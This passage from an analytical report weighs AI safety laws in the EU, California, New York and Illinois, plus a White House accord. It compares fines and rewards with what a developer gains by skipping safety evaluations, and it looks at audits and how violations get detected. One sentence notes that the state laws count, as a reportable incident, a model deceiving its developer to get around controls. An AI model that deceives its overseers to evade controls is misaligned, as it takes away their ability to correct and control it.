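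Other versions could let players talk before the race, announce the penalty in advance or only after a violation, and make it uncertain whether violations are detected. Each version would need roughly 135 participants to have the usual 80% chance of finding an effect as large as the apparent difference between the 10% and 60% risks. The real number is higher because this figure treats participants as independent, while paired players influence each other. The researchers should preregister the comparison before they recruit anyone.

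## Checking the penalties and rewards now in law

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that penalise developers of advanced AI for neglecting safety duties. Most of these penalties are far too small relative to the payoff gap to change a developer's choice. The laws contain almost no rewards, and California's legislature removed the most valuable one from its bill before passing it.

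### The European ceiling in days of turnover

The EU's AI Act has a separate article on fines for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to models that may pose a systemic risk.

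The largest fine, 3% of a year's turnover, equals about 11 days of turnover (0.03 × 365). By Becker's rule, if the chance of a sanction is 25%, that fine deters only shortcuts worth less than about 2.7 days of turnover.

| Chance of a sanction | Expected fine at 3%, in days of turnover | Expected fine at 7%, in days of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 12.8 |
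| 100% | 11.0 | 25.6 |

The 7% ceiling comes from Article 99, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces. This ceiling applies to practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, and has an alternative limit of €35 million. Article 99 also sets a ceiling of 3% or €15 million for breaches of other duties, including those of companies that supply high-risk systems. A developer that skips safety work on a general-purpose model therefore faces the 3% ceiling.

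In the earlier example, skipping a three-month safety evaluation was worth about $1.85 billion. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a fine of at most $600 million, or an expected $150 million if the chance of being fined were 25%. At that chance, the maximum fine would have to be 37% of turnover to deter the developer. The mismatch is even larger in the race model, where 3% of a lone violator's market income is 0.07 per round and the gap is 10.

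### What the day count leaves out

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. If Europe accounts for a quarter of a developer's turnover, losing that market for a year costs 91 days of total turnover, over eight times the largest fine. Like the trade penalties discussed earlier, this penalty works best if much of the prize comes from sales in the lost market.

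Reputational damage and lawsuits can also cost a company more than the fine. A scandal that drives away 3% of customers for a year costs as much in lost revenue as the maximum fine, and people harmed by a model may sue for damages.

Other omitted factors weaken the fine. The Commission must keep it proportionate, so a first violation is unlikely to bring the maximum. It also takes time for the provider to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and for the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. The ceiling also depends on the previous year's turnover. If turnover doubles every year, 3% of last year's turnover equals only 5.5 days of this year's turnover.

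The €15 million alternative raises the maximum fine for providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, it equals 110 days of turnover. But €15 million is very little compared with the prize, which a small developer can win just as a large one can.

The maximum fine for refusing an evaluation is the same as for breaking the rules. Unless the Commission fines the two separately, a developer that expects the maximum fine for what an evaluation would reveal loses nothing by refusing. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent violations, which protects developers that tried to comply and reduces the problem of mistaken fines.

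### Penalties in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar designs. Their main duties apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If they don't, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

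In California the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). New York's amended law allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same amounts.

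California and New York first considered larger penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts. The next table shows how long a developer takes to earn each sum in revenue.

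| Penalty | Developer with revenue of $500 million | Developer with revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 18 hours | 26 minutes |
| $3 million | 2.2 days | 1.3 hours |
| $10 million | 7.3 days | 4.4 hours |
| $30 million | 22 days | 13 hours |

For the larger developer, even the original amounts would have been far below the $1.85 billion gain from skipping an evaluation. To offset that gain, California would have to prove 1,850 separate violations, and New York or Illinois more than 600.

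The penalties are also small relative to the harm these laws are meant to prevent. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose skipping a test adds a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $10 million. If the state catches one such violation in four, Polinsky and Shavell's method of dividing harm by the chance of detection gives a fine of $40 million, which is 40 times California's maximum.

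In New York and Illinois, the main penalties apply only to large developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic information about the model. But a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could break these duties without risking the $1 million penalty. In the five-developer race described earlier, a single developer outside the scheme won the whole prize.

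New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The stated penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, or $365,000 plus fees for a full year. This is a weaker threat than shutting violators out of the market would be.

### How the states would detect a violation

In an AI race, the most important violation under these laws is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois list ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the dangers of using a model inside the company. Neither state sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

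Han and colleagues study voluntary commitments in which both developers make the same promise. The state laws require each developer to make a promise but let it choose what to promise, so a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to promise little.

Incident reports won't reveal most broken promises, because a developer that skips a test without causing an accident has no incident to report. Nearly all the incidents that New York and Illinois define involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Both states require a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

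The states differ more in their other means of detection. In California, employees can report dangers, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. New York's final law omits both third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

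Illinois has the strongest system, and Skadden describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its framework and met the related publication requirements. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also protects whistleblowers and normally requires developers to summarize, every three months, any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

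The auditor's pay is the weak point. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. The payment cannot depend on the result, which stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report but leaves the auditor with a flat payment. In the model of Bova and colleagues, flat payments encourage lax auditing. An auditor that misses a violation keeps its fee, and the Act's penalties for breaking the safety duties apply only to developers.

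A developer might even prefer to skip the audit. If each missed audit counts as one violation, skipping costs the developer at most $1 million the first time and $3 million each year after that, plus any penalty for failing to publish the report. For a company with revenue in the billions, that could be cheaper than letting an auditor find a serious breach.

Enforcement costs New York and Illinois relatively little because large developers each pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Illinois puts the penalties it collects in a fund connected with its attorney general. This gives the office a small financial incentive to win cases, but the penalties are low enough that suing a large company could cost the state more than it recovers.

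### Rewards in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers can then choose to hire one to assess their systems. The law doesn't certify developers or their models. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

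A developer that passes an assessment gains only one legal benefit, and it is uncertain. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The developer can use a good audit in its defence, but the court may still find it liable. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system, which limits the law's value for advertising.

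The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that offered much more, giving civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model.

The enacted rule is worth much less to a developer than full immunity would have been. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of facing a $5 billion lawsuit and, without an audit, a 60% chance of losing it. If a good audit lowers the chance of losing to 50%, the enacted rule is worth $10 million to the developer, while full immunity would be worth $60 million. Even $60 million is small compared with a gap of $1.85 billion, though it could pay for a thorough audit.

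The cost of immunity falls on injured people, who lose their right to compensation, so it doesn't appear in a government's budget. Immunity also gives developers less reason to deal with dangers that certification doesn't cover. Dropping it from SB 813 left the bill with little reward to offer developers, but kept the pressure that liability puts on them.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026), describes a public registry that opens by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct audits the law covers. Auditors must be independent of the companies they audit, and the public can report misconduct. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer it to the attorney general.

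This gives developers no reward, but unlike in Illinois, it gives auditors something to lose. The threat works only if somebody discovers that an auditor was careless, and the summary doesn't mention routine re-checking of audits. Legislators also relaxed one rule. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, whereas the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

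Auditors pay for the registry through annual fees. In August 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would owe $250,000 and would probably pass it on to the companies it audits. High fees could keep small auditors out and leave developers with few to choose from.

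### Other rewards, enacted and proposed

When the Commission sets a fine for a general-purpose model, EU law already requires it to take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. This works as a reward, because a provider that signed a code and tried to follow it might pay less. The reduction cannot exceed the fine, so at a 25% chance of a sanction its expected value is at most 2.7 days of turnover.

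SB 53 also created CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the cluster's users as start-ups and researchers. The cluster may help people who study AI safety, but a large developer doesn't qualify to use it by taking more precautions.

The proposal closest to a reward for frontier developers is Illinois's SB 3444, which a state senator introduced in February 2026. This bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency.

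The bill would reward publication more than safety. A developer with a weak protocol would get the same protection as one with a strong protocol, and any developer could claim it at little cost. The earlier version of SB 813 at least made immunity depend on an outside body's certification.

Governments could also favour safe developers when buying AI systems, give them tax relief or offer them prizes. SB 813 includes none of these measures. A purchasing preference is worth the profit on the extra contracts it brings. If it brought a developer $500 million in sales at a 20% margin, it would be worth $100 million. That is ten times the value of SB 813's rule on evidence in the example above, but still a small part of the gap.

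### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on oversight and sets no penalties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that these controls work, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

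Gan argues that this will not slow the race. Audits don't change what drives laboratories to speed up in the model described earlier, such as how much they gain by arriving first.

Audits could still make development safer at any given speed, but Gan finds that laboratories would then race faster and lose part of the benefit. If every laboratory raised its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 10%, its share for capability research would rise from 50% to 59%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. If audits instead made safety research twice as productive, the probability would fall to 32% if the laboratories kept the same speed, but only to 44% after they sped up, so they would lose 29% of the gain.

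Even this reduction from 75% to 44% would be a strong reason to support audits, if they achieved it. But Gan doesn't model how well auditors work, so the result doesn't show whether audits would achieve it. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether audits are working.

Audits may matter more as preparation for a limit on the speed of development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint can depend on early warning of a rival's progress, which audits could provide. An auditor that already tracks a laboratory's capabilities could also check whether the laboratory keeps to an agreed share of computing power. This would require companies to let auditors share at least their conclusions with rivals or a regulator.

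Auditors would also affect speed directly if they could block a release until the model passed its tests, but Gan's account of the accord mentions no such power. The accord suggests that governments might later write its steps into law. Gan points out that this would make the controls binding but still let each laboratory choose its speed.

A speed limit agreed at the companies' regular meetings could conflict with competition law. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

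### The schemes compared

The last column of the table gives the design step that each scheme neglects most.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Trigger | Largest penalty or reward | Who detects violations | Who pays for oversight | Most neglected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | Breaking the rules or obstructing the Commission | Fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million | AI Office, with alerts from scientists | Public budget | Sizing the fine |
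| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Missing reports, false statements or breaking their own framework | $1 million per violation | Developers' reports and whistleblowers | Public budget | Sizing the fine |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Mainly developers' own reports | Developers | Detection |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, or missing an audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Auditors, whistleblowers and developers' reports | Developers | Motivating auditors |
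| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | An audit to an identified standard | Evidence in a lawsuit | Designated auditors | Audited developers | Providing a real reward |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Misconduct | Loss of registration | State agency and the public | Auditors | Finding what auditors miss |
| White House Accord | Six companies | None | None | Internal teams and outside auditors | The companies | Limiting speed |

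These fines carry little danger of over-regulation, because a fine too small to deter violations in the dilemma region of a short race is also too small at lower risks, where the gap is larger. But they may be costly for what they achieve, because a state has to keep bringing cases if it doesn't deter violations.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later, so neither state could have penalised a developer in 2026 for breaking its own framework. That leaves the EU and California, where the fines imposed will be a better guide to what developers face than the maximum fines, because the European Commission must keep its fines proportionate and California ties its penalties to the severity of the violation.

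The laws may work better together than separately. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion that broke all four for the first time would risk about $603 million in fines, $600 million of it from the EU. Illinois adds only $1 million, but its published audit reports could help the Commission decide what to investigate. If they raised the chance of an EU sanction from 25% to 50%, the expected EU fine would double from $150 million to $300 million. That increase would deter developers far more than Illinois's own penalty, though the total would still be only about a sixth of the gain from skipping the evaluation.
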